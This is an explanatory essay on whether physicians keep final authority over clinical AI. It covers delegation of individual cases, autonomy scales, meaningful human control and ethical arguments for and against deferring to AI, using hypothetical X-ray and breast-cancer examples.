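# Physician final authority and case-by-case delegation in clinical AI

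## How a physician can decide, delegate a case and ask for reasons

Clinical AI is software that takes in patient data, such as an X-ray, blood results or consultation notes, and proposes or carries out the next step in care. Some programs only display a finding, while others draft prescriptions, order tests or adjust doses. PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, reports in its review *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) that most products on the market are still at the lower two of four levels of autonomy, "assistive" and "semi-autonomous". PHTI also says that the full value of AI in medicine depends on progress towards the upper two, where the software acts under supervision or alone.

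Designers who want both the speed of clinical AI and a physician's judgement can combine three features. Final authority is the physician's power to accept, change or reject what the AI proposes before it takes effect, or to reverse it afterwards. Case-by-case delegation means letting the AI decide for one particular patient or task, with the power to take the decision back. A request for reasons is when a physician asks the AI why it proposed or did something. Each feature can exist without the others. For example, a physician may have to sign every order without being able to ask why the AI wrote it, or an AI may explain its decisions when nobody has the power to stop it. It is an open question whether a physician with all three powers controls what happens to the patient or is only held responsible for it.

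### Where designs differ

A physician with final authority can review an AI's action before or after it happens. If she reviews it beforehand, nothing reaches the patient until she approves it. Afterwards, she has to notice that something went wrong and then undo it, which may be impossible. She can cancel a scan that the software ordered an hour earlier, but she cannot take back a dose of insulin. *Drafting* an order for approval and *placing* it are therefore different levels of agency, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) says of AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps in a row. It advises putting human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions rather than adding it as "a nominal final review". The physician overrides the AI whenever she departs from its recommendation or cancels its action, before or after the fact.

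A person or a rule also has to determine whether the physician or the AI decides a given case, a step called allocation. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) described three designs for a team of one human and one software agent, which they later tried out in a simulated triage task. Under "data-driven decision support", the human makes every decision and the agent advises, so there is nothing to allocate. Under "dynamic task allocation", the agent passes decisions that involve moral values to the human and keeps the rest, but the human can change this allocation at any time. Under "supervised autonomy", the agent decides everything while the human watches, mainly to correct the agent before the next round. None of these designs starts with the human choosing which cases to delegate. In case-by-case delegation, the physician allocates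 the cases instead of the AI, and the AI decides the ones she delegates.

Sorting cases takes time, so it matters whether the physician or the agent does it. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that under dynamic task allocation, people may feel in control simply because they can change the agent's sorting, when in practice they lack the time to check it properly. A physician who allocates the cases herself avoids this problem, but she has to judge which cases are safe to delegate before anyone has worked them up.

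A fixed rule can replace both. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose delegation criteria that separate the cases an algorithm handles alone from those in which it supports the clinician. For kidney medicine, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) recommends explicit thresholds for which actions run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which the system must escalate. Such rules create standing delegation, which is advance permission for the AI to decide a whole class of cases without approval of each one. One existing example is UpDoc, a system cleared by the American regulator, the FDA, in 2025 that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to a physician's column in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (2026),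 clinicians set the targets and limits, within which the system may also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. An AI defers when it passes a case to a human instead of deciding it.

An agent can give its reasons unasked or only on request. Van der Waa and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation. A confidence explanation states how sure the agent is, perhaps by showing how often it was right in similar cases. A feature attribution shows which observations weighed in the decision. It is quick to read but does not explain why those observations mattered, and it can mislead. A contrastive explanation gives the grounds for choosing one option over another, which comes closest to what people want when they ask "why?", but the agent has to know which alternative the questioner has in mind. In 2021 the researchers thought that agents could not reliably infer this from an open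 question in a task of such moral complexity. They saw contrastive explanations as workable where only two decisions were possible, where the contrast never changed or where the human had time to specify it. A chatbot will now answer any open "why?" fluently, but fluency does not make the explanation accurate to the reasoning behind the decision, which the researchers also required.

When a clinical AI explains every recommendation, the physician has more to read on each case and can ignore the explanations if she is hurried. Giving reasons only when she asks avoids the extra reading until she has a doubt. But she won't ask about an error she doesn't suspect, so reasons on request help most with errors that already look odd.

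### One patient, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old former smoker has a persistent cough, and his chest X-ray shows a faint shadow near the right collarbone. The shadow is an early tumour, but the AI classifies it as a rib crossing a blood vessel.

With advice only, the AI attributes the shadow to overlapping structures and advises no follow-up in a note beside the film. Nothing happens until the physician has read the film and written her own report. She has the film and the patient's history in front of her, so she is well placed to recognise the shadow and stop the error. But if she read the note before she looked at the film, she may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues list a similar problem among the drawbacks of pure advice, that the agent's answer can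 sway people without their knowing it. If she too writes "no follow-up", the remaining chances to catch the error lie with the family doctor who sent the patient, and with the patient himself if he comes back when the cough gets worse.

The AI can also draft the report and a letter to the family doctor, and hold both until the physician presses a button to confirm. As when the AI only gives advice, she can stop an error before anything leaves the department. But with advice only, she has to write the report whether or not she agrees with the AI, whereas here she can agree with one click and has to rewrite the report only if she disagrees. If she does nothing, neither document is sent, which protects the patient from a wrong action but also delays a right one.

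In the third arrangement the physician delegates the case. On a crowded afternoon she reads the request form, glances at the film, thinks it looks clean and passes it to the AI with permission to finish. The AI signs off the report and sends the letter. She could have prevented the error by keeping the case. The AI could have prevented it by deferring, but it misread the shadow with full confidence and so did not defer. She can take the case back until the letter goes out, and asking for reasons is most useful before then. If she asks why the man needs no follow-up and the answer mentions the rib, she may look at the rib. Once the letter is out, she can still correct the report and telephone the family doctor if she discovers the error. But she is less likely to notice a missing scan than one the AI ordered by mistake, because only the mistaken order would appear on somebody's list.

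Under standing delegation with later sampling, the department agrees in advance that the AI may file every X-ray it rates as clear, and radiologists re-read a random share each month. No physician sees the film on the day, so the AI's own rule for deferring is the only safeguard between its mistake and the patient. Suppose, for illustration, that the department files 2,000 films a month this way, that the AI wrongly clears one in 500, and that radiologists re-read 5 per cent. Four patients a month then go home with a missed finding. Assuming that the second reader sees what the AI did not, re-reading catches on average 0.2 of these cases a month, or one every five months. The department can therefore learn, slowly, that its permission was too generous, and withdraw it. If the AI wrongly clears the film of the man with the cough, there is a one-in-twenty chance that a radiologist will re-read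 it, some weeks later.

### Placing the arrangements on a scale

Liu and Liu propose a five-level scale for such distinctions in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026). The right-hand column below applies each level to the X-ray patient.

| Level | Name | What the AI may do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supply information | Shows an earlier film beside the new one |
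| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend | Notes "no follow-up needed" |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that waits for a human's authorization | Drafts the report and letter for the physician to confirm |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without authorization of each case | Files the films it rates as clear |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt as it goes | Plans and re-plans his scans over several years |

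Liu and Liu classify each pairing of a task and an action within a hospital's workflow, rather than the product as a whole, so the same program can be at A1 when it comments on a film and at A3 when it files one. They set the level by who may execute the action and whether a human authorizes it for the case at hand. They separately describe the configuration by how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead in time the system acts and whether its scope can change.

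They draw two boundaries across the scale. The "action-enablement boundary" is between A1 and A2. At A2, the AI begins to prepare ready-to-run actions, and a human must give explicit, informed, case-specific authorization before they are released. The "delegation boundary" is between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the AI may execute actions without case-specific authorization at the time. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) places its critical transition at a similar point, between advice and delegated execution.

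Three of the four arrangements are easy to classify: advice only is A1, the order to confirm is A2, and standing delegation is A3. The delegated case is harder. When the physician hands over the man's X-ray, she explicitly authorizes the handover for this one patient, which resembles A2. But she cannot have been informed about the action that follows, the signed report with "no follow-up" in it, because it did not exist when she gave her permission. Since Liu and Liu classify the pair of task and action, the stricter reading puts the delegated case at A3, along with a department that lets the software file 2,000 films a month.

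That result is defensible, but it loses the difference between a physician judging that this man's case suited the machine and nobody considering him at all. The size of that difference also depends on how much she delegated. If the AI can only file the film as clear or order a scan, and she would accept either, her permission comes close to informed authorization of the result. If it can also start treatment, her permission is closer to open-ended approval. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, offers a possible remedy. It recommends reporting autonomy along several dimensions, including who approves high-risk actions, who overrides the system and who remains accountable, because a single label can hide such differences. Liu and Liu want each deployment to have an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the AI may do and under what conditions.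 That record could include a separate entry for who allocates each case. The American Medical Association asks for something similar in non-binding guidance of October 2026. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers should define both the AI's permitted scope of action and the oversight it needs.

Liu and Liu's article is a viewpoint, and they say their worked examples illustrate the classification but do not establish that delegated action is safe. They regard greater autonomy as optional, so A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They also call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. The delegated case would be a good one to include in those tests.

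An older classification in medical ethics divides decision-support systems into conventional, integrative and fully automated (or autonomous). A conventional system takes patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrative one gathers data by itself, presents its result and writes it into the patient's record. A fully automated one reaches decisions with no clinician directly present. The classification is based on how much of the work the software does and does not separately account for when authorization happens, which is where a confirmed order and standing delegation differ. It also classifies whole systems, although under case-by-case delegation the same program may be conventional for one patient and fully automated for the next.

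### What would count as control

A level on a scale shows who authorizes what, but not whether the person authorizing it is in control. To discuss control, medical ethics has borrowed the concept of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners, including the British group Article 36, demanded that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The demand won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required.

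Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop an account of meaningful human control, starting with cases that fall short of it. A person "in the loop" may have too little information or too few options to affect what matters, like an operator whose only task is to push a button when a light comes on. Someone who does affect the outcome may still be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and holding a person responsible without them is unfair and hard to enforce in court. A radiologist with eighty drafts to confirm before lunch is in much the same position as the operator pushing the button. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) attributes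 the weakness of such nominal operators to incomplete knowledge, short decision times and automation bias, the human tendency to passively accept what automated systems provide.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their positive account from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

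Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The paper explains the factual side of this condition with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system must be right about this film, and its answer must also depend on what the film shows, so that it would flag the shadow if it were a tumour but not if it were a rib. The paper cites a program that told wolves from huskies with great success, but did so by detecting snow in the background. An X-ray program would fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the portable machine used for very sick patients instead of the disease. Probabilistic systems can pass if someone sets a reasonable threshold for reliability. The moral side concerns what people want done with the facts. Suppose the man has told his physician that he would refuse treatment for cancer and wants no more tests.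 A system that reads the shadow correctly but still orders the scan fails on the moral side, because it has not responded to his reason against looking for a tumour.

The tracing condition requires that a system's actions can be traced back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. That person need not have been in command at the critical moment. A drunk driver cannot steer properly when the accident happens, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this reasoning to pilots, who rely on automatic collision avoidance in split-second emergencies. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglected this duty, responsibility for a collision traces back to him. If he fulfilled it, responsibility may trace back to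 designers or inspectors. In the X-ray department, responsibility for a delegated case traces back to the handover, where we must ask whether the physician understood how the AI handles faint shadows near the collarbone. Under standing delegation, responsibility traces back to whoever approved the rule.

Neither condition mentions the physician. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, so long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other humans along the chain, such as designers or legislators. They add that a system under such control can still pursue bad goals. A hospital could therefore satisfy both conditions through a careful committee and a well-built program, and leave the physician on duty little to do but sign. To judge whether the physician herself has control, one has to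 ask whether the system responds to her own reasons about the particular patient, and whether she understands enough for its actions to be traced back to her.

Medical writing has mostly left that question vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the term "meaningful human control" in connection with health, and found no robust concept for the field. Twenty-eight of the publications gave the idea one or two paragraphs, and only eight mentioned tracking and tracing. Those that named who exercises control most often named clinicians. One of the more precise passages quoted in the review, on surgical robots, says that control is not meaningful if it amounts to "a perfunctory validation of robotic actions", without the time or the grounds for an informed judgement. Hille and colleagues also warn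 of a "labelling gap", in which the label of meaningful human control is used to justify a system that nobody has shown to be acceptable in its setting. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) states that existing governance frameworks still do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous.

To make the concept testable, van der Waa and colleagues propose three measurable parts. Experienced control is the human's own sense of being in control, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and interviews. Researchers can assess compliance with ethical guidelines by checking the joint behaviour of the human and the agent against the field's written rules. Compliance with the human's moral values goes beyond those rules, since people can follow them and still behave badly. Researchers can assess it by asking team members whether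 they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. None of these parts requires a human to approve each action. On their account, even standing delegation can meet the criteria if the people who instructed the agent beforehand find that it acts as they wished.

Two of these three measures rely on self-reports, which can miss the influence of the agent's advice. The proposal describes pure advice as a design in which humans are expected to experience complete control, but it also lists unnoticed bias towards the agent's advice as a drawback. A physician with this bias would score high on experienced control. She might well approve of the team's conduct too, since the agent's advice helped to form her view of the case. Only the comparison with guidelines doesn't depend on her own judgment, and it records what the team did without showing whether she would have stepped in had the AI been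 wrong. Testing that requires giving her a wrong answer from the AI and observing her response.

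## Arguments for and against leaving the last word to the physician

The ethical case for giving physicians the last word over clinical AI rests on three premises. The first is that only a person can bear responsibility for what happens to a patient. The second is that choosing a treatment means weighing the patient's values, which no calculation can do for the patient. The third is that when the physician and the AI disagree, someone has to settle the matter before treatment can start. None of these premises proves that the person who decides must be a physician, and they support final authority more strongly for some decisions than for others.

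### The case for final authority

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) defends the premise about responsibility using the work of Edmund Pellegrino, who saw medicine as a moral practice whose goal is the good of the sick person. On his account, a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. An AI does none of these. Omeljančiuk and colleagues regard any fluent ethical reasoning from a language model as imitation and don't expect larger datasets to change that. A clinician, by contrast, publicly commits to using her knowledge for the patient's benefit.

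Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, add an argument about motives in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026). According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed physicians at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases, but see accountability as the clinician's lasting role. They argue that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things go badly. This is plausible, but accountability can also make decisions worse, as when a physician orders a needless scan to protect herself.

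Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that adding an opaque AI program to a medical decision makes a difference, even though medicine already spreads responsibility over teams, consultants and protocols. They reason that each member of a team can in principle explain her part, and the others can question or overrule it, whereas the program may shape the decision without anyone being able to reconstruct how. They also respond to an objection from Gordon and Gunkel, who base moral status on an entity's relations with others rather than on inner properties such as free will. Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer that the relation that matters in medicine is the face-to-face encounter with a suffering person, which an AI cannot enter. This answer applies better to family doctors than to radiologists, who report on many people they never meet.

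Even if only people can bear responsibility, a physician need not decide every case. When a hospital gives an AI standing authority to make certain decisions, the people who approved that rule can be held responsible for it. The premise that only people can bear responsibility therefore requires that someone be responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't settle who.

The premise about values favours leaving the decision to someone at the bedside. Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Diagnostic tools have long helped with the first question, and AI now also helps with the second by listing options. Omeljančiuk and colleagues leave the third to a person, because the answer depends on the patient's life and wishes as well as the evidence. Parsons and Rodman point out that trials and guidelines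 reflect the populations researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that no trial measured. They write that departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, and that someone must be accountable for doing so.

This argument is strong for treatment but weak for reading an X-ray. The smoker's wishes affect what to do about the shadow near his collarbone, but not whether it is a tumour. The argument also gives the physician authority over the AI but not over the patient. Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that a patient may refuse treatment for bad reasons or for none, because it is his life. A physician, they argue, has discretion only because general rules cannot fit every patient, and only as long as she uses it for the patient's health, well-being and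 wishes.

Funer and Wiesing conclude that the physician's discretion is negotiable. If a standard or technology serves the patient better, it may legitimately limit what she can decide, and she may even have a duty to use it. She has no right to ignore an AI that improves decisions for her patient, but she has the right, and sometimes the duty, to depart from its recommendation if she has arguments that it is not the best for him.

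The remaining premise, that someone must settle conflicts, comes from *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022). When two people disagree and one of them breaks the tie and goes ahead, we usually hold that person responsible for the result. An AI cannot take this role, because it does not care whether a decision is wrong and is not affected if it is. The physician must therefore break the tie. Kempt and colleagues say she has the "prerogative to be wrong", meaning that the decision is hers to make even if she decides against the AI and turns out to be mistaken.

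### Three breast-cancer patients

Some differences between a physician and an AI don't call for a tie-break. Kempt and colleagues define a conflict as any mismatch between the diagnosis a physician expects and the one the AI gives. They sort conflicts by cause, using the example of a physician who sees three patients and consults an AI for a second opinion on breast cancer.

The physician copies the wrong information about earlier cancer treatment from one patient's file and plans as if there had been none. The AI's output correctly refers to that treatment, so the mistake is the physician's and she has to correct her assessment. For a second patient, who has no complaints, the AI reports a very late stage of cancer with little chance of a cure. It soon emerges that the program has misread the images. Kempt and colleagues call this a malfunction, and here the physician's view should prevail.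 Only the conflict over the third patient is a proper disagreement. The physician finds no cancer, the AI reports an early stage of the disease, and neither has made an identifiable error. The physician can see how the AI reached its result, and she is not certain enough of her own to dismiss it.

The three kinds of conflict are distinct on paper, but in the clinic each begins with the physician and the AI giving different answers. The physician can call the conflict a mistake or a malfunction only after someone has found the error. Even a later biopsy does not settle whether there was a malfunction, because a reasonable reading of an ambiguous image can still be wrong. The physician therefore needs her authority before she knows which kind of conflict she is in, and she needs a way to find out.

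For this reason, Kempt and colleagues attach a condition to what they call meaningful disagreement. Between people, both sides must recognise that the other may be reasonable and offer reasons. If someone insists on a diagnosis and refuses to explain it, there is nothing to debate. With AI, the physician must be able to understand how the suggested diagnosis came about. If she doubts the AI only because she had thought otherwise, she merely perceives a disagreement. In their account, asking for reasons matters because a useful answer can turn that mismatch into something she can weigh.

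The condition is hard to meet when a program relies on evidence that physicians cannot assess themselves. Kempt and colleagues discuss radiomics, the computer analysis of image features that the eye cannot judge. They reply that a physician who deliberately orders such an analysis should expect surprises, so even a surprising result can count as a meaningful disagreement. Physicians also use radiomics where they have no other way of producing the evidence, so they often have no earlier opinion for it to contradict. The point about surprises loosens the condition a good deal, because ordering an analysis on purpose doesn't help anyone understand its result.

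Funer and Wiesing ask for less, because they think the medical reason a recommendation works makes no difference to serving the patient. They note that evidence-based medicine has long judged treatments by their results in clinical studies. On this view, good test results justify using the AI. Funer and Wiesing still want explanations where possible, because these can help a physician notice that a general result does not fit her patient, perhaps because he belongs to a group missing from the training data. Their position seems more workable, since it lets a physician learn from an accurate program that she cannot fully understand.

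Some ethicists doubt that a physician can disagree with a program. Kempt and colleagues partly share this doubt, because a program that detects patterns does not know what they represent, and a physician can no more disagree with it than with a parrot. If every mismatch between her diagnosis and the program's output counted as a disagreement, the physician would have to defend herself against what may be an arbitrary misreading. Kempt and colleagues also report an objection by Matthias Braun and his co-authors, who consider the term "conflicting diagnoses" a misnomer because most clinical situations have no single right way forward and most diagnoses are judgements of relative certainty.

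Kempt and colleagues answer that some systems now do most of the cognitive work in a diagnosis, so physicians will perceive a mismatch as a disagreement, whatever philosophers call it, and hospitals need rules for dealing with it. They predict two harmful reactions. A physician may stop proposing riskier diagnoses, such as rare diseases, because a wrong diagnosis looks worse if it differed from the AI's. Or she may wait for the AI's output and fit her own diagnosis to it, which avoids disagreement but leaves her without an independent opinion. The AI then becomes a "shadow expertise" that competes with her own while she alone carries the responsibility. Braun's objection does not remove this pressure, because a physician who knows that several answers are defensible may still feel that she has to explain why hers differs from the AI's.

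### Who has to justify what

Kempt and colleagues want a physician who rejects an AI's proposal to explain why. The proposal should have a baseline of reasonableness, and rejecting it without adequate reasons is as problematic as brushing aside a colleague's second opinion. Her willingness to take full responsibility if the AI turns out to be right is not enough, because being in charge doesn't entitle her to disregard evidence.

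Kempt and colleagues appear inconsistent about whether this shifts the burden of proof to the physician. In their main argument, they admit that it shifts the burden of justification, but on ethical rather than epistemic grounds. The physician owes an explanation because she is responsible for the patient, not because the AI counts as the better judge. In their conclusion, they write that their account does not shift the burden to physicians. The two statements are compatible only if the conclusion refers to the epistemic burden alone. Even then, the distinction is of little help to the physician, who still has to write the justification.

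Their view of blame adds to the pressure. They find it plausible that when two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis, the one who consulted an AI deserves less blame because she considered more perspectives. They also suggest that a physician may be less to blame if the AI agreed with her wrong diagnosis. In both cases she remains responsible but may not be blameworthy. This is fair to an individual physician who did her best. As a general practice, however, it makes agreeing with the AI the safer choice, because a physician who agrees has nothing to justify and less blame to fear.

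Funer and Wiesing worry about the same imbalance. They note that in other fields, people who reject an AI's recommendation often have to present more and better evidence than the recommendation was based on. They know of nobody who wants to require physicians to follow AI, but they fear that without legal safeguards recommendations could become "quasi-commands". Omeljančiuk and colleagues object to workflows that process accepted findings automatically and require a justification only for disagreement. They want departing from the output to be as easy as accepting it. If a hospital adopted Kempt and colleagues' duty to justify rejections in its simplest form, a text box that opens whenever the physician disagrees, it would create the workflow that Omeljančiuk and colleagues object to.

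Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand argued in 2022 for a symmetrical burden of proof, under which physicians would have to justify agreeing with an AI as well as disagreeing with it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) returns to this argument. A physician and an AI may agree for different reasons, and both may be wrong. If physicians have to explain themselves only when they disagree, the AI serves to confirm what they already believe, and its agreement can strengthen a false belief. Since nobody knows beforehand whether the physician or the AI is right, Pozzi and colleagues consider it unwarranted to require an explanation only for disagreement.

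In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, a physician answers a yes-or-no question about cancer correctly for 800 and an AI does so for 900. If their errors are independent, both will be right about 720 women and both wrong about 20. They will disagree about the other 260, and the AI will be right about 180 of those. A department that re-examined only the disagreements would find 180 of the physician's 200 errors, and fewer than 3 per cent of the agreements it left alone would be wrong. A department with little time should therefore start with the disagreements, so some unequal treatment of agreements and disagreements is warranted.

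But the errors may well overlap, because a faint tumour is hard for both the physician and the AI to see. If both are wrong about the same 80 women instead of 20, re-examining the disagreements finds only 120 of the physician's 200 errors. The other 80 women have a wrong answer that appears confirmed. The case for symmetry is therefore stronger as an argument about who must give reasons than about which cases to check first. A department could also ask physicians to justify a random share of their agreements. This would take time, but physicians could no longer count on avoiding paperwork by accepting the AI's output.

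### The case for deferring to the AI

The same women can illustrate why some philosophers would have the physician defer to the AI. If she prevails in every disagreement, 800 women get the right answer, compared with 900 if the AI prevails and 850 if a coin decides. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) borrows this track-record argument from the debate about human experts. It holds that when someone else is reliably more accurate than you, adding your own reasons to theirs risks making the result worse. The strict conclusion is that the AI's output should replace the physician's reasons altogether, a view Lange calls AI preemptionism.

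The argument does not account for a physician who overrides the AI selectively. Suppose she overrides it for only 60 of the 260 women over whom they differ, and is right about 40 of them. Then 920 women get the right answer, 20 more than if she always deferred to the AI. To improve on the AI, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides, although she is right in fewer than a third of all the disagreements. Final authority therefore helps these patients only if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about, and experiments are needed to find out whether she can.

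Lange himself rejects preemptionism. An impressive track record can make an AI appear infallible, and users may assume that it has considered everything they know. It also doesn't show the signs, such as hesitation or an obvious error in reasoning, that help people notice an unreliable expert. And a physician who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output has no basis for judging it. Lange therefore wants users to treat the AI's output as one strong reason among others. By default, a user defers to an AI with a well-established advantage, unless the question lies outside the area for which the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI reaches a different conclusion, or the user has independent reasons that the AI's output plausibly doesn't reflect.

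The exception for reasons the AI did not consider will rarely apply to a radiologist who reads the same film as the AI, but will nearly always apply to a physician who has just spoken to the patient about treatment. Lange's rule thus gives the AI the most weight on factual questions, where the argument from values is weakest.

Pozzi and colleagues describe two earlier arguments for deferring to AI. Grote and Berens (2020) argued that when a dermatologist and an AI classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence, deferring to the AI is reasonable because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch (2021) held that a physician's epistemic duty requires her to adopt the verdict of a superior AI, but warned that doing so would violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine. Pozzi and colleagues respond that claims about AI outperforming physicians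 are often inflated, and that accuracy leaves out experience, risk and the patient's own account. The first objection holds only while the evidence is poor, and Parsons and Rodman already accept that AI outperforms physicians at diagnosis from written cases. The second objection would remain even if AI were shown to be more accurate.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue instead that physicians have a duty to consult a tool that has been proven accurate, but never a duty to defer to it. This is convincing for treatment decisions, but on purely factual questions it may lead to fewer correct diagnoses unless the physician is good at judging when to override the tool.

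Lange's argument, however, is about what a physician should believe. A physician could defer to the AI on nearly every film and still keep full authority over all of them. Funer and Wiesing's position goes further, because it allows limits on physicians' discretion wherever those limits serve patients better. Under their position, if a department found that its physicians' overrides on some narrow task did more harm than good, it could require a second reader before an override, or perhaps abolish overrides for that task.

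### Whether one rule fits every disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any general rule will work, and illustrate why with a hypothetical emergency. A 75-year-old patient arrives with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. Clots in the lung can kill if untreated, but the smallest ones may not need treatment. This patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, which make blood thinners risky. Guidelines leave room for judgement. An AI that is as good as clinicians at such recommendations advises a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without medication. The patient is stable and has told her about bad experiences with these drugs.

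Deferring to the AI would ignore what Dr Parker learned from the conversation, while simply overruling it would disregard a warning that might make her reconsider. Kempt and Nagel separately proposed in 2022 that a second physician's opinion be required whenever an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge. In this case, a second opinion could delay urgent treatment, and the second physician might suggest another drug. Dr Parker could also choose a short course of blood thinners, a compromise that neither she nor the AI had proposed. She could repeat a test, adjust a dose or ask a specialist.

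The right response to a disagreement depends on its source. Dr Parker and the AI may have different evidence, since only she has seen and heard the patient. They may have the same evidence and weigh it differently. Or they may differ on which danger matters most. A full dose guards against the clot and monitoring guards against bleeding, so both recommendations are cautious. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements is undesirable, and that some disagreements are worth sustaining because they reveal real uncertainty.

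They are right that overruling is understudied. They found few documented cases of patients harmed because a human overruled a correct AI, so they rely on a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They criticise official guidelines for leaving users to judge when overruling is necessary, but their own conclusion leaves the physician in much the same position. Without a protocol, somebody still has to choose between the full dose, the short course and monitoring before the patient deteriorates, and in their example that person is Dr Parker. They want her to use her authority with more imagination, which presupposes that she has it.

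### Whether the last word amounts to control

A physician can have the last word and still have little control over the decision. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe clinicians who keep all the accountability after losing the power to decide, and call this a crisis for the profession. Parsons and Rodman similarly say that a clinician's ownership of a decision is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome.

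That condition is hard to meet with case-by-case delegation. A physician who hands the smoker's X-ray to the AI has reasoned about whether to delegate the case, but not about whether he needs a scan. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, she is responsible for the handover and perhaps nothing more. The tracing condition is more lenient, because it allows the result itself to be traced back to her handover.

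Funer and Wiesing write that, to use her authority, a physician needs enough information to assess the AI's recommendation, the competence to combine it with the patient's wishes, and working conditions that leave her a real choice. A staff shortage can take away that choice even when she is allowed to override the AI.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues set out five requirements for meaningful human control. The clinician's judgement must take precedence over the system's output. Workflows must not push her towards accepting it. She must be able to trace and understand outputs well enough to see where they do not fit. Patients must know when AI is involved. Clinicians must remain free to choose among the tools their institution provides. For image analysis, where programs are often least transparent, Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept a minimum in which the clinician knows the system's tested performance,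 its known failures and the population it was trained on. This would satisfy Funer and Wiesing but not meet Kempt and colleagues' condition, because such knowledge does not explain the particular result.

The clinician's freedom to choose tools is also hard to reconcile with the argument from the patient's values. Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not extend to limiting the tools a clinician needs for safe care. On this view, a patient who does not want an AI to read his scan would have a right to know that it will be used but could not prevent it.

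The review by Hille and colleagues found no robust concept of meaningful human control in 42 health publications, which shows how little agreement there is on such requirements. They coded 168 passages for questions such as what the control is for, who exercises it and when. Depending on the question, between 103 and 161 passages gave no answer. The purpose of control was missing from 124 passages, while 23 mentioned compliance with ethical or legal norms and 22 mentioned the attribution of responsibility. Timing was missing from 146. Only six passages criticised the concept as a guiding principle, one of them because a surgical robot may have to act without human control in some emergencies for the patient's sake. The review stops at 2021, so it does not cover later attempts at a definition, such as the five requirements.

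According to Hille and colleagues, people treat meaningful human control as a settled idea, although nobody has clarified how it connects a particular clinical setting with the moral and legal values at stake there. They call this the theoretical gap. How control relates to the physician's responsibility, for example, is unsettled. The usual view is that she is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, but the review also found the reverse view, that she may have a prior duty to make sure there is control and may be at fault if she goes ahead without it. On that view, a radiologist who confirms reports faster than she can read them could not excuse herself by saying that she had no real control. She would have to explain why she kept confirming, which is a reasonable demand if she can refuse the pace but a harsh one if her employer sets it.

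Hille and colleagues also warn of the labelling gap, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. They point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still be used irresponsibly. A hospital might give its physicians time, explanations and an easy override, and then use the AI to decide which patients are too expensive to treat. A well-informed physician would have signed off on every refusal, so the label would be accurate. Whether the hospital should be refusing these patients at all is a separate ethical question.

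## What health professionals experience: a triage simulation and interviews

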